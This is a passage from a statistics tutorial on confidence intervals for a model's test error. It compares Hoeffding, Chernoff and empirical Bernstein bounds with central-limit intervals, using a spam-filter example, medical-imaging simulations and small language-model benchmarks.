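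For small λ this is almost the moment generating function of a normal variable with variance σ². The remaining steps are as before, and the resulting interval is

R̂ ± [ √(2σ² ln(2/α)/n) + ln(2/α)/(3n) ].

If the filter's true error rate is 0.05, its losses have variance 0.0475. The two terms are then 0.0187 and 0.0012, which add up to a margin of ±0.020, less than half of Hoeffding's.

The developers can't use this interval because it requires σ². Under 0–1 loss σ² = R(1 − R), so anyone who knew the variance would practically know the error rate. An upper bound on the variance would also work, but the only one known without further information is 1/4, which gives a margin of 0.044, slightly wider than Hoeffding's. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, therefore treat the known-variance interval as an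 "oracle" benchmark for methods that use only data.

For 0–1 loss, the Chernoff interval nearly meets that benchmark. It tests each candidate error rate p using the variance p(1 − p) that a 0–1 loss with that error rate has, so it needs no separate variance estimate. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* shows that the Chernoff margin is roughly √(2R̂(1 − R̂) ln(2/α)/n), which is Bernstein's main term with the observed error rate substituted. For the filter, this formula gives 0.0187, about the same as the average of the two actual margins. Bernstein's approach is more useful for graded losses, whose variance can be far below R(1 − R).

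### Paying for an unknown variance

Replacing σ with the sample standard deviation s, as the central-limit interval does, would forfeit the finite-sample guarantee, because s is sometimes too small. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace σ with an upper limit computed from the data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

σ ≤ s + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

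The proof bounds how much changing a single loss can lower n·s². The reduction is at most 1, and the squares of the largest possible reductions for the n losses sum to at most n/(n − 1) times n·s². A quantity that satisfies both bounds rarely falls far below its expected value.

Write L for the logarithm of one over the error probability given to each statement. Putting the upper limit on σ into the main term of Bernstein's inequality produces

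√(2s²L/n) + √(2L/n) · √(2L/(n − 1)).

The second product is at most 2L/(n − 1). The small term that was already in Bernstein's inequality adds at most L/(3(n − 1)), and 2 + 1/3 = 7/3. The *empirical Bernstein* interval is therefore

R̂ ± [ √(2s²L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)) ], with L = ln(4/α).

The 4 comes from splitting α in half twice, first between the two sides of the interval and then, on each side, between the bound on the average and the bound on σ. This makes L larger than in the known-variance interval by ln 2, or about 0.69.

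For the filter, L is 4.38 and the two terms are 0.0204 and 0.0102, so the interval is 0.05 ± 0.031. The margin is 0.0107 larger than the known-variance margin, with 0.0088 of the increase coming from the uncertainty about σ and the rest from the larger logarithm. The sample standard deviation is 0.218, but the upper limit on σ is 0.312, the standard deviation for a filter that misclassifies 11% of messages.

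Both sides of the interval use the same upper limit on σ, so only three statements have to hold. L can therefore be ln(3/α), which lowers the filter's margin slightly, to 0.0293. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas note that the main term can match Bernstein's in large samples if one splits the error probability carefully, which means giving the statement about σ a small share that shrinks as n grows. With 1,000 messages this barely helps, because most of the excess is in the other term. Giving the statement about σ a tenth of α brings the margin to 0.0292.

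The term 7L/(3(n − 1)) makes the interval wide in small samples. With 11 examples or fewer, it is more than 1 by itself, so the 95% interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1 whatever the losses are. At an observed error rate of 5%, the empirical Bernstein interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's only after about 206 messages. André and colleagues found a similar crossover, at about 200 cases, for the typical model in their medical image segmentation data.

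How much using the variance narrows the interval depends on the loss. The table gives the 95% margins with 1,000 examples for the filter's mistakes and for the graded loss from the previous section. Both losses average 0.05, but the graded loss has a different standard deviation, 0.08. The Bernstein row treats the sample variance as the true variance.

| Interval | Variance it uses | Mistakes | Graded loss |
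|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1/4 | ±0.043 | ±0.043 |
| Chernoff | p(1 − p) for each candidate p | −0.0165, +0.0210 | −0.0165, +0.0210 |
| Empirical Bernstein | sample variance, plus a correction | ±0.031 | ±0.018 |
| Bernstein | true variance | ±0.020 | ±0.008 |

For the rate of mistakes, the Chernoff interval is clearly the best of the three that developers can compute. For the graded loss, the empirical Bernstein interval is slightly narrower, and its advantage grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 examples, the empirical Bernstein margin would be 0.0034, compared with about 0.006 for Chernoff.

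Nowak and Tánczos found the same trade-off with ratings on a five-star scale from a cartoon caption contest. Their method builds a confidence set for the shares of the five possible ratings, then finds the smallest and largest averages that the set allows. To reach a given width, empirical Bernstein needed about four times as many ratings as their method in small samples, and the Chernoff interval needed almost three times as many in large samples.

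Seldin describes the split-kl inequality, another option for losses with only a few possible values. A loss of 0, 1/2 or 1 is the average of two 0–1 variables, one indicating whether the loss is at least 1/2 and the other whether it is 1. The Chernoff bound applies to each variable, and the union bound combines the two results. Betting intervals, covered in a later section, adapt to the variance without splitting the loss.

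### What the guarantee requires

A finite-sample guarantee requires a known range for the loss, and that range has to come from the loss's definition, not from the largest loss in the test set. A thousand losses below 0.2 don't rule out a loss of 1 that occurs once in 10,000 examples. These methods don't apply to losses with no upper limit, which cause trouble for the central-limit interval too.

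The bound depends on independence because the proof uses it to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. In the extreme case where all 1,000 losses are copies of one fair coin toss, the held-out average is always 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from its mean, but the margin of Hoeffding's interval is still 0.043.

Hoeffding's inequality and Maurer and Pontil's bound both hold for independent losses from different distributions, and the target is then the average of their means. If the developers test 500 messages from business accounts and 500 from personal ones, the interval covers the average of the filter's two error rates. Any difference between the two groups adds to the sample variance, which can only widen the empirical Bernstein interval.

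Suppose the target is the filter's error rate on a fixed archive of messages, and the developers label a random sample drawn without replacement. The draws are dependent because each message can appear only once, but the Chernoff and Hoeffding intervals remain valid. Both are derived by bounding the expectation of an exponential of the sum of the draws. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the expectation of any continuous convex function of the sum, including the exponential, is no larger than it would be if the sample were drawn with replacement.

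The guarantee holds for any shape of loss distribution and any test set size. With a single test message, Hoeffding's margin is ±1.36, so the interval contains every possible error rate and its coverage is 100%.

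## Why the concentration intervals are wider

For the spam filter, the central-limit margin is ±0.0135, the empirical Bernstein margin is ±0.031 and Hoeffding's is ±0.043, although all three intervals claim 95% coverage. The extra width has four causes, and at α = 0.05 each has a definite size:

| Cause | Effect on the central-limit margin | For the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's formula has 1/2 in place of the loss's standard deviation σ | multiplies it by 0.5/σ | × 2.29 |
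| The exponential method gives 2.72 in place of the normal quantile 1.96 | multiplies it by 1.39 | × 1.39 |
| The empirical Bernstein bound uses part of α for an upper limit on σ | multiplies it by 1.09 | × 1.09 |
| The empirical Bernstein bound has a second term of order 1/n | adds 10.2/(n − 1) | + 0.0102 |

Multiplying the filter's central-limit margin by the first two factors gives Hoeffding's margin, 0.0135 × 2.29 × 1.39 = 0.043. The last three rows convert the central-limit margin to the empirical Bernstein margin. For 0–1 loss, the Chernoff interval has only the factor of 1.39, so its average margin is 0.0188.

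The central-limit margin is a fair benchmark because no valid interval can be narrower in large samples. Austern and Mackey (2022), in *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose an inequality bounds the probability that the held-out average exceeds R by more than u standard errors, and suppose that for infinitely many n the bound is below the normal tail probability by some fixed amount. The true probability converges to the normal tail probability, so it must exceed the bound at some of these n, which makes the inequality false. They then use a theorem of Romano and Wolf to show that a valid margin, multiplied by √n, can't converge to a value below zσ. In large samples, then, a ratio above 1 is a defect of the particular inequality, and a later section covers the methods that bring it down to 1.

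### Hoeffding's worst-case variance

Dividing Hoeffding's margin, √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), by the central-limit margin, zσ/√n, cancels n:

√(ln(2/α)/2) / (zσ) = 1.358 / (1.960σ) = 0.693/σ.

At a fixed confidence level, the ratio r of the Hoeffding interval's width to the central-limit interval's width does not depend on the number of test examples. Under 0–1 loss, σ = √(R(1 − R)), where R is the error rate, so r depends only on R. Hoeffding's interval needs r² times as many examples to reach the same width.

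| True error rate | σ | Hoeffding width ÷ central-limit width | Examples needed for equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 1.4 | 1.9 times as many |
| 20% | 0.400 | 1.7 | 3.0 times as many |
| 5% | 0.218 | 3.2 | 10 times as many |
| 1% | 0.099 | 7.0 | 48 times as many |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 21.9 | 480 times as many |

Hoeffding's interval is therefore widest relative to the central-limit interval for the most accurate predictors. At an error rate of 50%, 1/2 is the correct standard deviation, and the remaining factor of 1.4 in width comes entirely from the exponential method.

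For graded losses, replacing the variance with an upper bound widens Hoeffding's interval in two steps. The first step replaces the variance with R(1 − R), the largest variance that a loss with mean R can have. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* uses this substitution to derive Hoeffding's simplest bound from his variance-based one. The second step replaces R(1 − R) with 1/4. For the graded loss from earlier sections, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.08, the first step multiplies the width by 2.7 and the second by 2.3. Together with the factor of 1.39, they make Hoeffding's interval 8.7 times as wide as the central-limit interval. The Chernoff interval uses only the first step, so it is 3.8 times as wide as the central-limit interval.

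The same comparison in sample sizes is perhaps more useful to someone planning a test. These are the numbers of examples that give a 95% margin of ±0.01 (averaged over the two sides for Chernoff):

| Interval | Error rate 50% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Central-limit | 9,604 | 1,825 |
| Chernoff | about 18,440 | about 3,500 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 23,900 | about 6,000 |
| Hoeffding | 18,445 | 18,445 |

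The central-limit figures also appear in the supplement to the study by André and colleagues, who used them to choose how many test sets to simulate. Coverage is a proportion, so estimating a coverage near 95% to within one percentage point takes 1,825 simulated test sets. Allowing for a coverage as low as 50% takes 9,604, which they rounded up to 10,000.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes tests of whether a system such as a language model understands a subject. It compares Hoeffding's and Chernoff's bounds for estimating how often the system gives ridiculous answers. That rate should be close to zero, and Hoeffding's bound is extremely loose for rates that small. A test built on Chernoff's bound needed fewer than 10,000 samples.

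### What the exponential method loses

The factor of 1.39 would remain even if the held-out average were exactly normal and its variance known. Let X be a standard normal variable, representing the error of the held-out average measured in standard errors. The exponential method gives, for any λ > 0,

Pr(X ≥ u) ≤ E[e^(λ(X − u))] = e^(λ²/2 − λu).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = u, where it equals e^(−u²/2). The true tail probability, for large u, is approximately

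e^(−u²/2) / (u√(2π)).

The bound has the right exponential part but lacks the factor 1/(u√(2π)). At u = 1.96 the bound is 14.6%, nearly six times the true probability of 2.5%.

The excess arises because the method replaces a step function, which is 1 when X ≥ u and 0 otherwise, with the curve e^(u(X − u)). The curve touches the step at X = u and lies above it everywhere else. Exactly half of the 14.6% comes from values of X below u, which are outside the event X ≥ u.

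For the bound to fall to 2.5%, u has to be √(2 ln(2/α)) = 2.72 instead of 1.96. The normal probability beyond 2.72 is 0.33% on each side, so in large samples a "95%" interval of ±2.72 standard errors has 99.3% coverage. Hoeffding's interval for the filter is much more conservative. If R is 0.05, the interval misses it only when a batch has 7 or fewer mistakes, or 93 or more, which happens less than once in ten million batches.

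Refining the exponential method can't recover the missing factor. The method's bound is a product with one factor per loss, and *On Hoeffding's inequalities* notes that Hoeffding's bounds are already the best of that form. Nobody improved on them until 1995, when Talagrand combined the method with a change of probability measure. *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015) describes the result as inserting a missing factor of order 1/t, where t is the size of the deviation. But Talagrand's bound has an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to compute an interval.

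Bentkus found a computable improvement by replacing the exponential with a squared function that is zero below a threshold. In large samples this lowers the multiplier from 2.72 to about 2.43, which is still 1.24 times the normal quantile. Austern and Mackey prove that Bentkus's tail bound is at least twice the normal tail probability in the limit. In their plots of interval widths with known variance, the Hoeffding, Bernstein and Bentkus margins also stay above the optimum at every sample size.

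The loss shrinks at higher confidence levels. Setting the approximate normal tail equal to α/2 gives

z² ≈ 2 ln(2/α) − 2 ln(z√(2π)).

The first term on the right is the square of the exponential method's multiplier. The second term grows much more slowly as α falls, so the ratio of z to the multiplier gets closer to 1.

| α | Exponential method, √(2 ln(2/α)) | Normal quantile z | Ratio | Ratio for empirical Bernstein, large n |
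|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 1.96 | 1.39 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 3.26 | 2.58 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| 0.001 | 3.90 | 3.29 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0.000001 | 5.39 | 4.89 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

*Asymptotic Optimality Theory of Confidence Intervals of the Mean* (Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja, 2025) studies intervals as α tends to zero while n grows. Its results cover procedures that are valid at every n and whose endpoints converge to fixed values. If n grows more slowly than ln(1/α), every such interval ends up covering the whole range of possible means. If n is proportional to ln(1/α), the smallest possible limiting width is above zero, and intervals from relative-entropy bounds attain it. If n grows faster, the width of those intervals shrinks to zero. For 0–1 loss, the relative-entropy interval is the Chernoff interval. It can be optimal in this limit and still be 39% wider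 than the central-limit interval at α = 0.05, because the limit never holds α fixed.

Small values of α come up in practice. For example, developers who compare 100 versions of the filter with a union bound need each interval at α = 0.0005, where the ratio is 1.17. The central-limit interval is also less reliable at small α, because it relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail. With 1,000 messages, a true error rate of 0.05 and α = 0.000001, R lies above the central-limit interval whenever a batch has 25 mistakes or fewer. This happens with probability about 0.00005, which is fifty times the nominal error probability for both sides together. Part of the Chernoff interval's extra width at such levels is therefore due to the central-limit interval being too narrow.

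### Estimating the variance

Maurer and Pontil's equal split of the error probability between the average and σ raises the logarithm in the main term from ln(2/α) = 3.69 to ln(4/α) = 4.38, which multiplies the width by √(4.38/3.69) = 1.09. Together with the exponential method's factor, this gives

1.386 × 1.090 = 1.51.

As the number of examples grows, the width of this interval approaches 1.51 times the central-limit width, whatever the loss's σ. It therefore needs about 2.28 times as many examples for the same precision.

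Splitting α equally is convenient, but it makes the interval wider than necessary. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that the equal split lengthens a one-sided 95% interval by 10.97% in large samples, and proves a sharper version of the inequality. If the developers had a million messages and gave the statement about σ only a thousandth of α, the upper limit on σ would be about 2% above the sample value. The interval would then be about 1.42 times as wide as the central-limit interval, instead of 1.53 times. Almost all of the remaining excess width comes from the exponential method.

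### The term of order 1/n

The second term of the empirical Bernstein margin, 10.2/(n − 1) at the 95% level, allows for large losses too rare to have appeared in the test set. The sample standard deviation is most misleading when the test set happens to contain too few large losses, because the sample mean and standard deviation are then both too low.

Some allowance of order 1/n is unavoidable. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n examples, a valid interval must include every error rate p for which the probability of no mistakes, (1 − p)ⁿ, is above α. It must therefore extend to about ln(1/α)/n, or 3/n at the 95% level. Maurer and Pontil's term is more than three times that, mostly because of the uncertainty about σ.

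The second term is larger than the first until n reaches about 12/s², where s is the sample standard deviation. This threshold is about 50 examples for a classifier that guesses at random, 250 for the filter and 1,900 for the graded loss. So low-variance losses, which should benefit most from a variance-based interval, need the most data before they benefit. The next table gives the empirical Bernstein width as a multiple of the central-limit width, assuming the sample variance equals the true variance.

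| n | Random guessing (σ = 0.5) | Filter's mistakes (σ = 0.218) | Graded loss (σ = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.56 | 3.93 | 8.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 2.27 | 3.57 |
| 10,000 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 2.16 |
| 100,000 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| Hoeffding, any n | 1.39 | 3.18 | 8.66 |

In the first column, empirical Bernstein gives a wider interval than Hoeffding at every sample size. This happens whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.459, because its main term alone is then larger than Hoeffding's margin. Under 0–1 loss, the standard deviation is this high when the error rate is between about 30% and 70%. Many hard benchmarks have error rates in this range, where adapting to the variance gives no improvement over Hoeffding.

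### Coverage and width on medical images

André and colleagues compared coverage and width on realistic data from 12 classification tasks, such as detecting fluid around the lungs in an X-ray, and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumor in a scan. They used 19 trained models for each task, for a total of 456 model-task pairs.

To measure coverage, they needed populations whose true averages they knew. None of the standard families they tried, such as the normal, beta and gamma distributions, fitted the models' scores adequately across the data, so they used kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed value with a small smooth bump and averages the bumps. For segmentation they fitted the distribution of scores, and for classification the distribution of the models' raw outputs. They treated each fitted distribution as the truth, drew 10,000 artificial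 test sets from it at each of nine sizes from 10 to 250, and computed every interval on every set. For a few classification measures they went up to 5,000 cases, with 3,500 test sets each.

The main segmentation score was the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct regions on a scale from 0 to 1. At n = 10, the t interval for the mean Dice score had a median coverage of 92.5%, compared with 88–89% for the three bootstrap intervals, because the Student quantile made the t interval wider. From about 50 cases onward, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which adjusts its endpoints for skewness, was as reliable as the t interval, and the percentile bootstrap was close behind.

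For accuracy at n = 10, the Wilson interval performed best. It tests each candidate error rate using the variance that rate implies. Its median coverage was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for the bias-corrected one. The difference mattered only with fewer than about 25 cases. In both kinds of task, the "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentile endpoints around the estimate, usually had the worst coverage.

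Skewness explained much of the difference between scores. For each pair, André and colleagues fitted the curve 0.95 + β/n to the measured coverage, so β describes how slowly coverage approaches its nominal level. Skewness accounted for about 48% of the variance in β, a correlation of 0.69. Their straight-line fit of β against skewness may understate the relation, because the Edgeworth expansion depends on the square of the skewness.

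Coverage improved most slowly for two scores that measure the average distance between the predicted and the correct outline. Distances have no upper limit, whereas a score between 0 and 1 with mean μ and standard deviation σ has an absolute skewness of at most max(μ, 1 − μ)/σ. With the percentile bootstrap, a typical pair needed about 25 cases to reach 92.5% coverage for the Dice score and about 75 for one of the distance scores.

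Some pairs did far worse than the median. In a set of skin images where 98% belonged to one class, seven models had 98% accuracy, and the percentile bootstrap's coverage at n = 50 was between 57% and 69%. The likely reason is that, at that accuracy, about 36% of test sets of 50 contain no mistakes, and the bootstrap interval then shrinks to a single point, as the t interval does.

The concentration intervals were much wider than the others. At the Dice score's median standard deviation across the 228 segmentation pairs, 0.22, Hoeffding's interval was 3.15 times as wide as the t interval. It was at most about twice as wide for the quarter of pairs with the most variable scores, and at least seven times as wide for the quarter with the least variable. The empirical Bernstein interval was wider than Hoeffding's up to about 200 cases. At 2,000 cases it was still more than twice as wide as the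 t interval, so it needed over four times as many cases for the same precision. These widths come from the formulas, not the simulations, and describe only segmentation. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, σ = 0.4 and Hoeffding's interval would be 1.7 times as wide as the t interval.

André and colleagues cite a survey of segmentation papers at a 2023 conference, in which the median test set had 62 cases. At that size and σ = 0.22, the t margin is ±0.056, Hoeffding's is ±0.17 and empirical Bernstein's is ±0.25. The last two are so wide that they give little help in deciding whether a mean Dice score of 0.80 is better than one of 0.70. The t interval's coverage at that size typically falls short by at most a few percentage points, which seems acceptable for an interval a third as wide as Hoeffding's.

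The paper describes the extra width as "the cost of finite-sample, distribution-free guarantees", which is only partly right. The guarantee does require some allowance for unseen losses at n = 62, but the limiting ratios of 3.15 and 1.51 are due to the two inequalities the paper tested.

The simulations also favor the t and bootstrap intervals because the fitted distributions put almost no weight far from the scores the models received, and some of the original test sets had fewer than 100 cases. If a model fails completely on one patient in a thousand, and the original data included no such patient, the failure will almost never occur in the simulated test sets either. The term of order 1/n in the concentration intervals allows for such failures.

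## Where the central-limit interval fails

Suppose the spam filter makes no mistakes on its 1,000 test messages. All the losses are 0, so their average and sample standard deviation are both 0. The Wald interval, which is the central-limit interval for 0–1 loss, is then the single point 0, which taken literally means the developers can be 95% confident that the filter never makes a mistake.

### Test sets without mistakes

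If the filter's true error rate is 0.001, it makes no mistakes on a batch of 1,000 messages with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%. The interval misses R in every such batch, so its coverage can't exceed 63%. With 100 messages, the probability of no mistakes is 90%, and coverage can't exceed 10%.

As earlier sections mentioned, Student's t interval and the bootstrap interval collapse to a single point in the same way.

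This happens in real evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues found normal intervals of zero width on two small tests of language models. One is a tool-use benchmark from the software company LangChain with 20 questions, in which a model spells out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. The other has 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and there the bootstrap intervals collapsed as well. A model with a true accuracy of 82% would get all 15 problems right on 5% of attempts, so a perfect score is weak evidence of perfect accuracy. (The next section gives the correct limit for a perfect score.)

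*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models with 30 observations per cell, avoided normal intervals for this reason. In one condition, all five measured frequencies for Gemini and all five for GPT were either 0/30 or 30/30, so a normal interval would have had zero width in all ten cells.

With one to three mistakes in 1,000, the Wald interval extends below 0. This happens whenever the observed error rate is positive but less than 1/(1 + n/z²), where z is the normal quantile. Cutting off the negative part does no harm, but it doesn't raise the upper limit, which is too low.

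The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage of the 95% Wald interval. For 1,000 messages it is:

| True error rate | Expected mistakes | Probability of no mistakes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 93% |
| 2% | 20 | below 0.001% | 95% |

Coverage is still only 87% at an error rate of 0.5%, where test sets without mistakes are rare. The remaining misses come mostly from test sets with one or two mistakes, which produce both a low estimate and a short interval.

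Coverage doesn't rise smoothly with the error rate. It falls from 95.0% at an error rate of 2.00% to 92.5% at 2.01%, because the interval for a batch with 13 mistakes ends at 2.002% and so includes 2.00% but not 2.01%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the same volatility in simulations. Wald coverage was consistently below 95%, and was lowest and most erratic for small test sets and proportions near 1.

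The interval can also cover R too rarely when the loss is graded, even if its width is never zero. Suppose a model's loss is usually close to 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but is 1 on one case in a thousand. R is then 0.05095. About 37% of test sets of 1,000 contain no such failure, and their intervals are roughly 0.05 ± 0.0006. Most of these intervals lie entirely below R, so coverage is only about 69%.

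Arawjo's default interval for graded scores is a t interval on the log-odds scale, which switches to an exact binomial interval when its width is zero. The switch would not happen in this example, because the sample standard deviation is small but positive.

### Every test-set size has a bad case

Testing enough messages fixes the coverage for any particular filter, but no number of messages is enough for every filter. For any test-set size n and any probability c between 0 and 1, a filter with true error rate R = 1 − c^(1/n) makes no mistakes on the test set with probability (1 − R)ⁿ = c. The interval is then the single point 0, which excludes R, so coverage is at most 1 − c.

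For c = 0.99, this error rate is about one in 100,000 with 1,000 messages and about one in 100 million with a million messages, and coverage is at most 1% in both cases. Since c can be as close to 1 as we like, the lowest coverage over all error rates is zero at every n, so the interval is not finite-sample valid.

This is compatible with asymptotic exactness, which holds for a fixed distribution as n grows. When mistakes are rare, coverage depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes, nR. The coverages in the table would therefore be nearly the same for a million messages at error rates a thousand times smaller.

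Derumigny and colleagues cite a condition that separates the classes of distributions on which the central-limit interval's coverage converges uniformly from those on which it doesn't. For large nonparametric classes, convergence is uniform if and only if

sup E[ ((Z − R)/σ)² · 1{|Z − R|/σ > λ} ] → 0 as λ → ∞,

where the supremum runs over all the distributions in the class and 1{·} equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The expectation is the share of the variance that comes from losses more than λ standard deviations from the mean. Extreme losses must contribute little to the variance, and the same λ must work for every distribution in the class.

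Rare mistakes violate this condition. At an error rate of 0.001, a mistake is 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, and mistakes account for 99.9% of the variance. For any λ, a small enough error rate makes nearly all the variance come from mistakes more than λ standard deviations above the mean.

If developers knew that R was between 1% and 99%, they would avoid the problem, because no loss could be more than about ten standard deviations from the mean. With 2,000 messages, they would expect at least 20 mistakes, and the interval's coverage would be about 92% or higher at every error rate in that range.

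A limit on kurtosis works in the same way. But under 0–1 loss with error rate R, the kurtosis is 1/(R(1 − R)) − 3, so assuming that it is at most 9 means assuming that R is between about 9% and 91%. This seemingly mild restriction on the distribution's shape therefore excludes most good classifiers.

Rescaling the loss to have unit variance doesn't help. Novak (2020) proves in *On the T-test* that the normal and Student approximations fail to hold uniformly even for bounded distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and gives lower bounds on the approximation error. The indicator of a rare mistake has such a distribution once it is shifted and rescaled.

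Simulations can't rule out such cases either, because they only cover the distributions someone chose to include. An average over them can also look good when coverage is poor for a few. Arawjo therefore reports the lowest coverage in any setting alongside a summary score that combines coverage and width.

### Losses without an upper limit

A loss between 0 and 1 at least has finite-sample valid intervals, such as those from Hoeffding's and Chernoff's inequalities. If the loss has no known upper limit and nothing restricts its distribution, no useful interval is valid. By the theorem mentioned earlier from Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, a valid 95% confidence set contains every number, true mean or not, in at least 95% of test sets. The theorem applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

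- every distribution in the class has a finite mean
- every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class
- any mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class.

The proof relies on a rare, enormous value that a sample is unlikely to contain. Suppose a model predicts delivery times in minutes, and its squared error averages 100. If one parcel in ten million is instead lost for 69 days, with a squared error of about ten billion, the expected loss rises to about 1,100. A test set of 1,000 deliveries contains no lost parcel with probability 99.99%, so the two situations produce almost the same data.

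If parcels sometimes get lost, a valid interval must contain 1,100 in at least 95% of test sets. It must therefore also contain 1,100 in at least 94.99% of test sets if parcels never get lost, even though the true value is then 100. Making the lost parcels rarer and their errors larger raises this bound to 95%, and the same construction works for any number above 100.

One of the theorem's corollaries, discussed in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023), implies that an interval with finite endpoints has a minimum coverage of exactly zero over the class. The central-limit interval always has finite endpoints, so its minimum coverage is zero at every sample size.

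Collecting data until the results look stable does not avoid the problem. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* that the theorem also covers random sample sizes, provided that sampling is certain to stop. The developers also cannot use the data to confirm that the variance is moderate. According to Chen's notes, the same reasoning shows that no upper limit computed from the sample can have a guaranteed positive probability of exceeding the true variance, or of exceeding the largest possible loss.

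Losses are usually nonnegative, so they don't satisfy the condition that every real number is a possible mean. Chen aims to show that nonnegativity allows a lower limit but no useful upper limit. A large loss missing from the held-out sample can still raise the mean by any amount, but a rare event can't lower the mean of a nonnegative loss by much. By Markov's inequality, the held-out average R̂ is below 20R with probability at least 95%, so R̂/20 is a valid lower limit for R.

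That limit is crude, and sharper methods probably exist. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests for data that need only be nonnegative, so even infinite variance is allowed. By the argument above, such a test can give a lower limit on the mean but never an upper limit, which is usually the more important one for a test error.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on methods that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, draws the same conclusion. Most of its chapter on estimating averages covers only bounded quantities, because without a bound such methods cannot give a finite interval for even the simplest average.

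Jain and colleagues describe the usual remedy, requiring every loss to lie in a known finite range. If B is the upper limit of the loss, a failure with probability q can raise the mean by at most qB. The allowance of about 3/n for the probability of failures that never appeared in the test set then becomes an allowance of about 3B/n for their effect on the mean. If the delivery model's predictions and the actual times both lie between 0 and 120 minutes, B is 120² = 14,400, and with 1,000 deliveries the allowance is about 43.

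Squared error is bounded only if both the labels and the predictions are. Developers can clip the predictions, but a range for the labels has to come from knowledge of the problem. Log loss is easier to bound. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it is unbounded only because p can be arbitrarily close to 0.

For example, suppose the spam filter's log loss is about 0.01 on nearly all messages, but on one message in 10,000 it gives the correct label a probability of 10^−100, for a loss of 230. The expected log loss is then 0.033. About 90% of test sets with 1,000 messages contain no such message, and their central-limit intervals are narrow ranges around 0.01 that miss 0.033, so coverage is about 10%. If the filter ever gave the correct label a probability of exactly 0, R would be infinite.

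Raising every predicted probability below 0.001 to 0.001 limits the log loss to 6.9. The developers can then use any of the concentration intervals, but R is now the error of the modified filter, so they should deploy that version. Hoeffding's interval is also wide because its margin is proportional to the limit. For 1,000 messages, the margin is 6.9 × 0.043 = 0.30, thirty times the typical loss.

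Weaker assumptions than a known range can also be enough. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, assume only a known bound on some moment above the second. Like a known range, these assumptions can't come from the test set. A later section describes intervals of this type.

### Evaluations with few questions

The examples above are deliberately extreme. Bowyer and colleagues examined how badly the normal interval does in ordinary evaluations of language models, which increasingly have few questions because expert-written questions are expensive. They cite a contract-analysis dataset of 510 labelled documents that cost an estimated $2 million, and FrontierMath, a benchmark of around 300 difficult mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

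Their basic simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 artificial test sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed every interval at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, which is the nominal coverage for a quantile of 1.78 instead of 1.96.

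Most of that shortfall comes from collapsed intervals. When the true accuracy is uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so the predictor gets every question right or every question wrong on a fraction 2/(n + 1) of test sets. That is 50% of test sets with 3 questions, 18% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 2% with 100. The interval collapses to a single point on these test sets and misses the true accuracy. With 100 questions, these misses account for 2 percentage points of the 7.5% miss rate, and intervals from the other test sets miss about 5.6% of the time.

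The average over uniformly distributed accuracies is therefore a poor guide to how often the interval collapses for a particular model. With 100 questions, a model that is right half the time almost never produces a collapsed interval, but a model with 99% accuracy gets a perfect score, and so a collapsed interval, on 37% of test sets.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, such as questions about the same passage. Each passage had its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution around the model's overall accuracy. Neither the plain normal interval nor the version with clustered standard errors reached its nominal coverage in small samples. For each pair of questions in the same group, the clustered version adds the product of their deviations from the mean score to the variance estimate. This estimate is noisy when there are few passages, and if all the answers are right,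 every deviation is 0 and the interval still has zero width.

With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the variance of the average is three times what the usual formula gives. The plain 95% interval then covers the true error about 74% of the time, however many passages there are. Clustered standard errors correct this when there are many passages.

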